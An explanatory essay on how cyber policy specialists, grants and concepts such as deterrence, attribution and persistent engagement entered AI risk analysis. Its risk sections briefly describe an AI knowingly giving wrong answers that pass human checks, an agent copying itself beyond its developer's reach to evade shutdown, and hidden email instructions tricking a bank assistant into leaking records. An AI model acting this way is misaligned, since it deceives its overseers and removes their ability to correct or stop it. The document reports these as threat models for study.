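# How cyber policy specialists and their concepts entered AI risk analysis

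## What cyber policy is and what AI risk analysis asks

Cyber policy is the study of how states use, restrain and defend against hacking. From about 2015, people trained in it began to work on artificial intelligence, bringing ideas about deterring attackers, naming those responsible for attacks, disclosing software flaws and agreeing on rules between governments. The field they entered, AI risk analysis, is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and what might prevent it. The two fields overlap most obviously where people use AI to hack. But AI risk analysts also study the possibility that software might act on goals nobody gave it, which cyber policy specialists had little reason to consider.

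### State cyber operations

A cyber operation is an intrusion into or disruption of computer systems for a purpose such as espionage or sabotage. Criminals run them too, but cyber policy is mostly about governments. Cyber statecraft is a government's use of hacking, network defense, and diplomacy about both as tools of policy.

Espionage copies information out of a network, while sabotage interferes with the network or the machinery that depends on it. The Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), noted that espionage is far more common, though the most famous cases are sabotage. Stuxnet, a virus discovered in 2010, destroyed more than 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium; analysts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. The Shamoon virus destroyed some 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012,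 and many blamed Iran. In December 2015, malicious code cut power to about 225,000 users of Ukraine's electrical grid for three to six hours. Nye judged that even these attacks had a modest overall effect on national security.

The distinction between spying and sabotage is clear in principle but often doesn't help a defender much, because both start with breaking into a network. A defender who finds foreign code in a power company's network cannot easily tell whether the intruder wants to read documents or eventually cut off the power. Nye adds that the intruder may have meant the defender to find the code, as a reminder of what the intruder could do.

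Many cyber operations depend on a flaw in someone's software. Specialists call the flaw a zero-day if the software's maker does not know about it and so has not issued a patch, or correction. Zero-days are valuable, but once the maker learns of the flaw and issues a patch, the attacker's tool stops working on every machine where the patch is installed. Libicki (2009), in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, counted this short useful life among the peculiarities of cyber operations, along with damage that is hard to predict and attackers who can easily hide who they are.

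### Why nuclear deterrence fitted badly

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening punishment or by making success unlikely. Nuclear strategists relied mainly on punishment because there was no good defense against a nuclear attack. Nye argues that this Cold War picture of deterrence later misled people thinking about hacking.

The difficulty that drew the most attention was identifying the attacker. William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, observed in 2010 that a computer virus, unlike a missile, generally has no return address, and that finding the attacker through forensics may take months. If an attacker expects to gain *G*, and the victim identifies the right culprit with probability *p* and then imposes a penalty *P*, the threat of punishment deters only if *p* × *P* is greater than *G*. When *p* is one quarter, the penalty has to exceed four times the gain, and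 a threat that disproportionate is hard to believe. The victim may also punish the wrong party. After intruders stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but by 2015 the US Justice Department had identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

The volume of cyberattacks also makes nuclear deterrence a poor model for cyber policy. Nuclear deterrence aims at total prevention, since a single failure would be a catastrophe. According to figures Nye cites, the Pentagon alone reported more than 10 million attempted intrusions a day, most of them trivial, and no government can threaten to retaliate for all of them. The more damaging cases also tend to fall short of an armed attack, as North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures did. Nye prefers to compare cyberattacks to crime, which governments try to deter but never expect to eliminate.

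Cyber weapons are also hard to use as threats because they depend on secrecy. A state can display its missiles without weakening them. But Lindsay and Gartzke point out in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that if a state displays a hacking tool, the adversary can patch the flaw or rearrange its network, and the tool stops working. They conclude that offensive cyber operations are "better used than threatened", the reverse of nuclear weapons. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defense, proposed selective disclosure as one way around this problem.

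Deterrence can still be useful, but Nye concludes that whether it works depends on who the adversary is and what the act is. Good defenses discourage attackers without anyone having to identify them. Economic dependence sometimes does too, when an attack would hurt the attacker's own economy, and norms can make the harm to an attacker's reputation outweigh the gains. The debate continues. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) argues for restoring accountability and punishment alongside defense. The US military, meanwhile, has moved toward persistent engagement, a doctrine of contesting adversaries continuously instead of waiting to retaliate.

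Much of this debate takes place in think tanks and universities. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, runs a Cyber Statecraft Initiative that brings technical people together with officials and publishes reports, recently on subjects including Russia's wartime hacking, the pricing of cyber insurance and how to measure whether security policy works. It also runs the Cyber 9/12 Strategy Challenge, in which student teams respond to a simulated crisis in front of judges. American University was its partner for the fourteenth Washington edition in March 2025, and the competition has also run in Cape Town and Costa Rica. Such programs train people to advise a government during an incident, when the facts are incomplete.

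### AI systems and how they cause harm

An AI model is a computer program that learns from data how to perform tasks, unlike an ordinary program, which follows instructions that engineers wrote. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human input. It may browse the web, run code, create files or hand part of the job to another agent. A chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent may have acted already. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, gives this as the reason an agent's failures are harder to catch before they do damage.

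The harms at issue are misuse, accident and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with an AI system, as when a hacker uses one to help attack a country's critical infrastructure. An accident is harm that nobody intended and the system did not predict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, gives the example of an agent running a power grid that has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes an outage. Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. An example would be an agent that copied itself to computers beyond its developer's reach and kept working after the developer had ordered a shutdown.

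Other people classify AI risks differently. Bengio and colleagues classify both accidents and loss of control as malfunctions, while Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from mistakes. Both groups also include harms that no single actor causes, such as upheaval in labor markets, and the concepts of cyber policy have little bearing on those harms.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of objectives other than those its developers or users intended. Shah and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which the system must knowingly cause harm against its developer's intent. An example is an AI that gives confident answers it knows to be wrong but that are good enough to pass human checking. They use "know" broadly, to include an instinctive bias the model picked up in training. Better information would have saved the transmission line in the power-grid accident, but it would not fix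 misalignment, because a misaligned system is already using its information to pursue a different objective.

Much of the literature conflates misalignment with loss of control. Bengio and colleagues treat misalignment as making loss of control more likely, but not as enough to cause it. The system would also need the ability to undermine human control, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. The concept itself may be part of the problem. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that writers on the subject seldom explain what control is before discussing its loss. The paper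 defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose some control when quite ordinary AI causes disruption, even if no AI system takes over.

Solving misalignment would not eliminate misuse. A system that faithfully does what its user wants will do so for a malicious user, unless something else stops it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse for this reason, although they do not think alignment has to increase it.

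### Safety and security

Security deals with failures that an enemy causes, while safety deals with those that happen without one. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) explains the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender attaches a checksum, a number calculated from the text. The receiver recalculates it, and a mismatch shows that noise has corrupted the transmission. The checksum is useless against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can calculate a new one to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a cryptographic code that depends on a secret key.

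Bengio and colleagues define the safety of an AI system more broadly, to cover malicious misuse as well as malfunction. "AI safety" often has this broader sense in the titles of reports and institutes.

Misalignment doesn't fit neatly under either safety or security. Lin and colleagues classify it as a safety problem because no malicious human is involved. Shah and colleagues take the second of their two lines of defense largely from computer security. They treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, restrict what it can reach and monitor what it does. Both choices seem defensible, because no attacker is behind a misaligned system, but a capable one might get around precautions designed only for accidents.

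### Four assumptions to test a borrowed concept

Cyber specialists disagree about a good deal, but much of their work leans on four assumptions:

1. A person or a state stands behind the code.
2. That actor has interests, and others can influence them.
3. The harmful thing is a separate object, which someone can find and fix.
4. Events leave officials time to decide.

These assumptions are an analytic device. Nobody has declared them as a doctrine, and most specialists could name exceptions. For a given concept from cyber policy, one can ask which of the assumptions it needs and whether they hold for AI. The answer will often differ by type of harm, so a concept that works for misuse may fail for loss of control.

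Analysts' tools tend to assume that someone is behind an incident. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) describes any intrusion by its adversary, infrastructure, capability and victim. Its main axiom, quoted in Recorded Future's *Applying Threat Intelligence to the Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, is that every such event involves "an adversary taking a step toward an intended goal". Misuse of AI fits the model without changes, but an accident has no adversary. With misalignment, one can treat the AI system itself as the adversary, as Shah and colleagues in effect do, but then the usual investigation goes wrong because it traces the activity back to a developer or user who never wanted the result.

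American policy assumes that adversaries respond to consequences. The first of six pillars in the White House's March 2026 cyber strategy is shaping adversary behavior, and each pillar mirrors earlier government policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026). The strategy, as quoted by TechRadar, describes using every instrument of national power to "raise the costs" of aggression. A government has an economy and a reputation to lose, but it is much less clear what an AI system has to lose, or whether a threat would change what it does. Plain defense has an advantage here because blocking an attack does not depend on the attacker's motives.

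The idea of a separate, fixable object comes from software flaws. A patch removes the flaw and ideally leaves the rest of the program working. Some AI problems also involve a separate object, such as a stolen file of weights or a bug in the software around a model. A dangerous ability is harder to separate from the rest of the model. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that removing one outright had remained elusive, and that the attempt might damage useful abilities too. Defenders and attackers, for example, use the same skill to find software flaws. A misaligned tendency could be even harder to isolate, since it would lie somewhere in the weights rather than in a line of code that an engineer could delete. A developer also cannot recall a model after publishing its weights.

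Cyber policy allows for slow responses. Malicious code may spread in minutes, but the political decision about it can wait for the forensic work, and a government can respond months later by diplomatic or economic means. AI agents shorten the time in which a person could step in. Shah and colleagues also think it plausible that AI systems will come to automate AI research itself, with each generation speeding up the next, which would leave developers "very little calendar time" to notice a new problem and react. They suggest that AI may therefore have to take on more of the safety work. The officials whom cyber specialists are used to advising could then no longer make some of the decisions.

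## How people, money and institutions moved from cyber policy to AI

It is unclear whether anyone has systematically counted the people who moved from cyber policy into AI. The evidence is a fairly good record of grants and a much patchier record of careers, mostly those of people prominent enough to have published biographies.

### The Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative

Cyber policy was a small field in 2014, and few foundations funded it. That year the Hewlett Foundation, a private foundation in California, announced a five-year, $20 million Cyber Initiative. In November, *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford* (Schaffhauser, 2014) reported that the foundation was dividing another $45 million equally among the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley, for new cyber policy programs. By October 2023, shortly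 before the initiative's planned end, the total had reached $163.6 million. Of this, $157 million went to 344 grants and $6.6 million to contracts, according to the *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), which the foundation commissioned from the consulting firm Informing Change.

The Hewlett Foundation started from three complaints about the field: governments and companies were spending heavily on security without much of a plan for governing it, few people understood both technology and policy, and those who did had no shared community or vocabulary. Its *Evaluation of network building* (2018) drew on more than 30 interviews with academics, officials, advocates, journalists and hackers. It confirmed that networks of experts already existed but were often not connected to one another, and that much of what the experts knew was not reaching government.

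Hewlett responded by funding institutions and training, and by helping experts explain the subject to journalists and officials. It also defined cyber policy broadly, to include encryption, surveillance, privacy and internet governance, so that grantees could keep working on their own specialties. The broad definition probably also made it easier for them to take up AI later without leaving the field. From 2017 the foundation gave larger and longer grants to fewer think tanks. Its "anchor" think tanks came to include the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the R Street Institute, the CyberPeace Institute and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

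Grantees and outside experts told Informing Change that the money had helped create think tanks able to hire researchers on "emerging cyber developments like AI and machine learning". Some of these researchers went on to government posts. This is the closest the evaluators came to documenting a migration, and they described AI as a topic within cyber policy. The finding is plausible, but many of the people who reported it had received the foundation's money, and the evaluators did not say how many researchers made the move.

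They also found that demand for cyber policy graduates was still low, even though universities were training more of them. The evaluators drew no connection with AI, but graduates who can't find jobs in cyber policy have a reason to look for work in related fields.

The evaluators expected the university programs to outlast the initiative. They were less sure about the think tanks, which might not find the money to survive without Hewlett. Some interviewees thought the foundation had made this problem worse, because its large early grants convinced other donors that their money wasn't needed. The foundation was more confident, predicting in *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* that the field would "persist and thrive".

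Hewlett returned in February 2026, announcing $10 million in exploratory grants for work on AI. Vanderbilt University (2026) announced that one of them gave $2.5 million to its Institute of National Security for research on AI-driven information warfare. That July the Hewlett Foundation (2026) followed with an initiative on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, which aims to spend $100 million through 2031. Eli Sugarman, a former director of the Cyber Initiative, is leading it in its startup phase. Its priorities would be familiar to a cyber specialist and do not include misalignment. They are defending power grids and hospitals, reducing the vulnerabilities that new technologies create, and helping governments agree on rules and norms.

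### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

CSET drew money from both fields, but in very unequal amounts. Georgetown launched it in January 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy's program on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

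Open Philanthropy gave its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It thought national security officials were too preoccupied with technological superiority. Having the best technology does not prevent accidents or "emergent effects", which arise from a whole system even though no single part shows them, such as arms races and the pressure on each side to strike first before it loses the ability to strike. Open Philanthropy took this argument from *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former navy secretary Richard Danzig, and judged that some of the most important risks from advanced AI were of these kinds. It wanted officials to hear about them from advisers they would trust.

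The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Two of the seven colleagues listed on the grant page came from cyber policy. Ben Buchanan was a Georgetown scholar of hacking and statecraft, and Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon and directed Harvard's Cyber Security Project. The others included a data scientist, a CIA specialist on Chinese technology, a former military judge, and Helen Toner, who came from the funder, Open Philanthropy.

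Open Philanthropy also had doubts about the grant. Nobody understood the risks of advanced AI well, so it worried that it might be too early to give policymakers useful advice, and that attention from security officials could provoke harmful regulation. It made the grant anyway and added $8 million and $38.92 million in 2021, bringing the total to just under $102 million. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) puts the total for 2019 to 2021 at $97 million and describes the center as almost entirely dependent on Open Philanthropy at the time.

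In November 2019, CSET announced a $2 million Hewlett grant for a Cybersecurity and AI project, CyberAI, led by Buchanan (CSET 2019). The project would study how far automation could improve network defense, whether it would raise the risk of accidental damage and escalation, and how it would affect stability between rival states. It would also study the security of AI systems themselves. Hewlett later added $3 million, bringing the total to $5 million over five years. By then the project had a new director, John Bansemer.

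Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET were about twenty times as large as Hewlett's grants for CyberAI. CSET is a better example of AI risk funders paying to hire cyber specialists than of cyber funders moving into AI, although Hewlett's evaluators count it among the think tanks that the Cyber Initiative anchored.

Buchanan described some of the project's early work in a 2026 interview, ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*. He started from a 2016 talk by Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking unit at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying. Joyce had divided an operation into steps:

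1. Study the target.
2. Get into its network.
3. Stay there unnoticed.
4. Move through the network to the right machine.
5. Produce the intended effect, such as stealing data.

Buchanan asked whether AI could help the attacker at each step of an attack, and concluded in 2019 and 2020 that in theory it could help with all of them. This is a sensible way to study misuse, but like the Diamond Model, it assumes that someone is behind the operation.

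### Ben Buchanan's path to the White House

Buchanan's is the best documented of the careers that crossed between the two fields. He took a doctorate at King's College London and, according to the Wilson Center's *Ben Buchanan*, was a postdoctoral fellow at the Harvard project that Sulmeyer directed. His first book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), was about how states misread one another's intrusions, and he had also written about attributing cyberattacks. His second book on hacking, *The Hacker and the State*, came out in 2020.

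Buchanan says he was already interested in AI before any of these grants. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said he began exploring it in 2014 and 2015, while working mainly on cyber operations. He had come to see those operations as a game of "cops and robbers on the internet" between attackers and defenders. He thought AI raised larger questions about intelligence and humanity, and he expected its effects to reach well beyond hacking.

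Buchanan says he became convinced between 2018 and 2020 that AI would matter for international affairs. Researchers were then working out scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves as its developers use more computing power and data. If progress depended on computing power, a government could influence that progress through the supply of advanced chips. In a *Foreign Affairs* article in the summer of 2020, he argued for paying more attention to computing power and less to data.

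He gave this account in late 2025, after the bet had succeeded, so it probably reflects some hindsight. But he says he simply found AI intriguing in 2015, and he doesn't claim to have known where it was going.

Matheny, who was already at the White House, hired Buchanan there in 2021 under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and other outside organizations. Records obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed the university each month. Buchanan stayed for all four years of the Biden administration. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan* lists him as having been director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, and Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025) dates his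 time as special adviser for AI from June 2023 to January 2025.

His best-known work there had little to do with cyber policy. In 2021 and 2022, he was part of a small group pushing for controls on the export of advanced chips to China. He told ChinaTalk that the official justification rested on uses such as nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and that the policy made sense even to people who did not expect very powerful AI. The idea of cutting off a rival's supply of hardware came from trade and arms control. His cyber background shows more clearly in the AI Cyber Challenge, which he championed in 2023. In this government contest, AI systems looked for software flaws and repaired them. Specialists can change fields without bringing many concepts with them, so a list of career moves does not show how much cyber policy influenced AI risk analysis.

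The appointment also drew criticism. Moskovitz had been a major investor in the first funding round of the AI company Anthropic in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government, and Anthropic later supported the chip controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz argued that AI companies were shaping policy from inside the administration through arrangements like Buchanan's. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper conceded that such ties do not show that donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often choose people who already agree with them. That seems right in Buchanan's case, because his interest in AI came first. It does not settle the broader complaint that a rich donor can choose which people with sincere opinions get positions where they can act on them.

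Buchanan now teaches at Johns Hopkins University and advises Anthropic, among other cyber and AI companies.

### Generals, ransomware experts and offensive researchers

Sulmeyer, by contrast, went back to cyber policy after CSET. He returned to government, became assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, and now works at Georgetown. In 2026 ChinaTalk interviewed him and Buchanan about an AI model's ability to hack. He could equally be described as a cyber specialist who spent time at an AI think tank or as someone who moved into AI.

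Paul Nakasone, a retired army general, had led the NSA and US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed him to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations on critical safety and security decisions for all the company's projects (OpenAI, 2024). The company wanted help protecting its training computers, customer data and model weights, and advice on how AI could help hospitals, schools and banks detect cyberattacks. This was close to his work in government.

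Some people saw the appointment as a threat to users. Roytburg (2024) reported that Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked NSA documents in 2013, told people never to trust OpenAI or its products. OpenAI was worried about thieves and foreign hackers, while Snowden was worried about the NSA, which Nakasone used to run. Nakasone, who also led Cyber Command, is the founding director of the Vanderbilt institute that received $2.5 million of Hewlett's new AI money in 2026.

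Organizations have moved as well. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that also works on nuclear crises, launched a Ransomware Task Force in December 2020. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Security Magazine's *The Institute for Security and Technology launches multi-sector Ransomware Task Force* lists law enforcement, insurers, companies and governments among the partners. The reasoning was that no organization could deal with the problem alone.

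By 2023 the Institute for Security and Technology was also working on AI. Its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) covers an initiative on access to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products, and a trip to an Interpol conference to present a map of how ransomware payments move. Alongside the task force, the institute now lists programs on AI risk reduction and chip export controls, and a survey of what national security professionals expect from AI. It kept its method of bringing together companies and officials who would otherwise deal with a problem separately.

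In 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology brought together AI companies, chip suppliers, data center operators and national security officials to plan how to reach Security Level 5, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Security Level 5 is a proposed standard meant to protect AI developers against the most capable state hackers. The project also aims to prevent loss of control of AI systems, which is unusual for work that began with concern about the theft of model weights.

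RAND, the research organization Matheny now heads, has hired at least one specialist from offensive cyber research. Erich Devendorf spent 15 years at the Air Force Research Laboratory and has experience in offensive cyber operations and red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. He now leads the AI security portfolio at RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on AI-enabled hacking as a weapon of war, includes his biography.

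Two of his co-authors worked or studied at institutions that Hewlett had supported. Daria Bahrami worked on critical infrastructure at the R Street Institute, advised the AI Cyber Challenge, and became head of policy at Dreadnode, a company that builds AI for offensive security. Tiffany Saadé earned a master's degree in cyber policy at Stanford and now works on AI security at the network equipment maker Cisco. Both still work mainly on security. Their biographies don't show that Hewlett funded their positions, but the foundation hoped to make careers like theirs possible.

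### Recruiting security professionals into AI safety

The AI safety community, the researchers and funders who worry mainly about catastrophic harm from advanced AI, has been recruiting in the opposite direction. Around 2020 it paid little attention to AI security. It became more interested as models improved and developers realized that someone might steal them. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives advice on careers addressing the world's largest problems, now has a guide to careers in AI security. An AI Security Forum has brought people from both communities together since at least 2023, and an AI Security Bootcamp offers free training to people whose employers won't pay for it.

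Recruitment has been difficult, partly because the AI safety community and security professionals use "AI security" for different work. The AI safety community uses the term for protecting models from attackers, for keeping highly capable systems under human control, and for rules that stop anyone from building or releasing dangerous systems without safeguards. Most security professionals see only the first of these as their job. They may also use the term for AI tools that help them catch intruders, or for making sure their company's use of AI complies with the law.

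Suppose a bank gives an AI assistant access to its customers' records. The bank's security team will want to know whether a stranger could trick the assistant into revealing those records, perhaps by hiding instructions in an email it reads. An AI safety researcher would also ask whether the assistant might get around its restrictions without being tricked. The bank has a budget for stopping outsiders, because a leak would bring fines and angry customers, but it may have nobody whose job includes checking what the assistant might do on its own.

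Security professionals who stay out of AI safety do so more because of their incentives than because they have considered and rejected it. Employers judge security teams on ransomware, leaks and audits. Many professionals are also tired of AI after a decade of vendors attaching the word to products that did very little. Warnings about superintelligence can sound to them like more marketing, or like science fiction. Those who do become interested often can't find a suitable job, because a few research organizations do much of the work on loss of control and want people with unusual backgrounds.

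Security specialists also disagree with each other. Some think the field now focuses too much on protecting AI companies from foreign spies, at the expense of weaknesses in the AI systems ordinary organizations already use. Perfect security at an AI developer would prevent the theft of its model weights but would not fix weaknesses in a bank's AI assistant.

The size of this mismatch is hard to judge because most of the evidence comes from people who work in both communities, some of whom sell training to close the gap. Regulation may narrow it. Employers that have to assess the risks of their AI systems will pay for staff to learn how those systems fail, and some of those staff may then become interested in failures the regulations don't cover.

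### Why they moved

Funding is the easiest explanation to document. CSET would not have existed in its actual form without Open Philanthropy's $55 million, and Hewlett's grants gave cyber specialists paid time to study AI. But funding explains why the jobs existed better than it explains why people wanted them. Buchanan dates his interest to about four years before either grant. Judging its own success in *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, the Hewlett Foundation similarly asked whether its grants had created the interest in cyber policy or followed it, and answered that they had done both.

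A second explanation is that AI changed hacking, though the first specialists to move were acting on a forecast of that change. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a Cyber Grand Challenge in which machines competed at finding and exploiting software flaws. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the machines could play against each other but were nowhere near the best humans, and that they did not even use machine learning. In 2020, CyberAI's conclusion that AI could help at every step of an attack was still theoretical.

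By 2026 the forecast had come true. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Sulmeyer told ChinaTalk that when he spoke to one of the software's original developers about it, the line went silent. Kemba Walden, a former acting US national cyber director, responded with *Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI can hack nearly anything and we aren't ready* (Walden, 2026). Officials like her didn't need grants to persuade them that AI was now part of their field. AI's effect on hacking is therefore a good explanation for the recent arrivals, but a weak one for those who came before about 2020.

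Deliberate recruitment fits the early period better. Open Philanthropy listed preparing people for key policy roles among CSET's goals. Within about two years, Matheny had moved from CSET to the White House and brought Buchanan after him. Recruitment at CSET is nearly impossible to separate from funding, because the grant that funded the center also paid for recruitment. Recruiters also tend to choose people who are already interested, so Buchanan might well have worked on AI policy anyway, though perhaps not at the White House.

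AI companies recruit too, and not only cyber specialists. In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the army, to advise on national security and work with US allies. This suggests that a company that hires someone like Nakasone may value knowledge of government as much as knowledge of hacking.

The most convincing account of the years around 2019 is that a few cyber specialists were already curious about AI, and a funder worried about AI risk gave them somewhere to work on it. Open Philanthropy had hired security experts in the hope that they would also worry about accidents. The hacking abilities of newer models have since attracted people without any recruiting. These newcomers have less reason to think about misalignment, because they came to AI out of concern that people would use it to break into networks.

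## Persistent engagement and the constant contest between states

For much of the 2010s, the US military built up its hacking tools mainly so it could threaten to retaliate with them. In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted a doctrine of continuous contest called persistent engagement. The command issued a brief statement in February and a 12-page *Command Vision* on March 23, according to the National Security Archive (2018).

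The idea came from three scholars who worked close to the military. Michael Fischerkeller is a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. Emily Goldman was a strategist at Cyber Command. Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, was the command's first scholar-in-residence. The theory and the doctrine developed together, so their agreement is not independent evidence for either.

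### The argument for keeping the initiative

Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, present continuous action as something that the structure of cyberspace forces on states. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Networks are interconnected, so a state can reach a rival's ministries, banks and laboratories without moving a soldier.
2. Rivals are therefore in constant contact, and each has to assume that the others are working on its networks now.
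3. Gains accumulate. One theft of weapon designs justifies no war, but years of thefts can shift the balance of power.
4. A state that waits for an attack serious enough to retaliate against will keep losing, because the damage comes in small pieces.
5. The state must therefore seize the initiative and keep it, fixing its own weaknesses before rivals exploit them and using rivals' weaknesses to disrupt their campaigns.

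Some good examples support the claim that gains accumulate. *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, a National Interest essay that accompanied the scholars' book *Cyber Persistence Theory*, cites North Korea, whose hackers got around sanctions and helped pay for its missiles, and China, which used stolen designs to shorten its weapons research. None of this came close to an armed attack, so a threat to punish armed attacks did nothing to stop it. It is much harder to say how far these thefts shifted the balance of power.

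Interconnection is more doubtful. *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Miller and Pollard, 2019) points out that classified networks, industrial control systems and China's national firewall already divide cyberspace into segments. AI could be divided in the same way, since a developer can train its most valuable model on computers that are cut off from the internet.

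The weakest step in the argument is from "waiting loses" to "seize the initiative". A state that loses by waiting could also make its networks harder to enter. Persistent engagement includes some of this work as "resilience". But Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, argue that if cyberspace lacks defensible borders, building fortifications is a more natural response than striking back. A reviewer in War on the Rocks also praised the book's analysis of structure but thought its policy advice was weaker.

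### Deterrence, defending forward and hacking back

Fischerkeller and Harknett kept deterrence for armed conflict and for cyber operations with equivalent effects, and proposed persistent engagement for everything below that level. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody has to use the weapons, whereas an operation under persistent engagement succeeds if a rival's campaign achieves less than it otherwise would have, whether or not the rival changes its mind. The aim of persistent engagement, in the words of the essay in The National Interest, is to "preclude strategic consequences, not shape mindsets".

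In its vision, as quoted by Miller and Pollard, Cyber Command also promised that persistent action could "influence the calculations of our adversaries" and clarify which behavior was acceptable. The doctrine therefore relies on two mechanisms, which its supporters often do not distinguish. The first is friction, which means disrupting rivals so that they have to spend time and money rebuilding. The second is bargaining, in which rivals learn each other's limits from what each side does. Unlike friction, bargaining cannot work on an opponent who learns nothing from it.

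"Defend forward" is a narrower term for operating outside one's own networks to stop an attack before it arrives. According to press reports, Cyber Command did this during the 2018 US elections by disrupting the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that spread propaganda on social media. Miller and Pollard thought the operation had reduced the risk to the elections without any apparent blowback, though they acknowledged that Russia might return with better methods.

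Persistent engagement also differs from hacking back, in which the private victim of an attack breaks into the attacker's computers on its own authority. US computer crime law generally forbids hacking back, and persistent engagement, as a doctrine for government forces, does not give companies permission to do it.

### The dispute over agreed competition

Fischerkeller and Harknett took the bargaining mechanism from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy. Schelling argued in 1960 that enemies who completely distrust each other still share an interest in avoiding accidental war, and that they can settle on limits without negotiating. Each side acts in a recognizable pattern and watches for the limits the other seems to follow. The United States might, for example, disrupt every intrusion into its power grid but leave ordinary spying alone, until its rivals inferred that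 the grid was off limits.

The following year, in *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) borrowed another Cold War idea, Herman Kahn's "agreed battle", in which both sides accept limits on a fight even if they don't fully share an understanding of them. The equivalent in cyberspace, agreed competition, covers everything above inactivity and below operations that do as much damage as an armed attack. They believe that states have tacitly accepted these outer bounds and are still working out what is acceptable inside them. They also think the arrangement could fail if states misread an ambiguous operation or try to make very disruptive ones seem normal, or if a state that keeps losing decides to escalate to war.

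Miller, a former undersecretary of defense for policy, and Pollard, a former intelligence officer, supported persistent engagement but objected to agreed competition. They thought it separated hacking from the politics that drives it. For example, North Korea hacked Sony Pictures over a film about assassinating its leader, and also threatened cinemas with violence. They argued that a theory confined to cyberspace would encourage officials to answer hacks only with hacks, when sanctions or indictments might work better, and that calling theft and election interference "agreed" would confuse allies. They also doubted that any stable understanding would emerge, because states cheat even on signed agreements.

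Fischerkeller and Harknett had already said that the United States did not accept Chinese theft or Russian election interference, and that the rules were still at an early stage. Replying to similar criticism from the scholar Max Smeets, they argued in *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence ‘Agreed Competition’* that American operations could help shape those rules. This answer is coherent, but it turns agreed competition from a description into a forecast. Miller and Pollard also found what looks like a real inconsistency. Fischerkeller and Harknett had advised a state with a lasting advantage to hold back because its weaker rival might escalate. If fear of escalation restrains the stronger state, deterrence is working where they had said it didn't apply.

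### Whether engagement calms or inflames rivals

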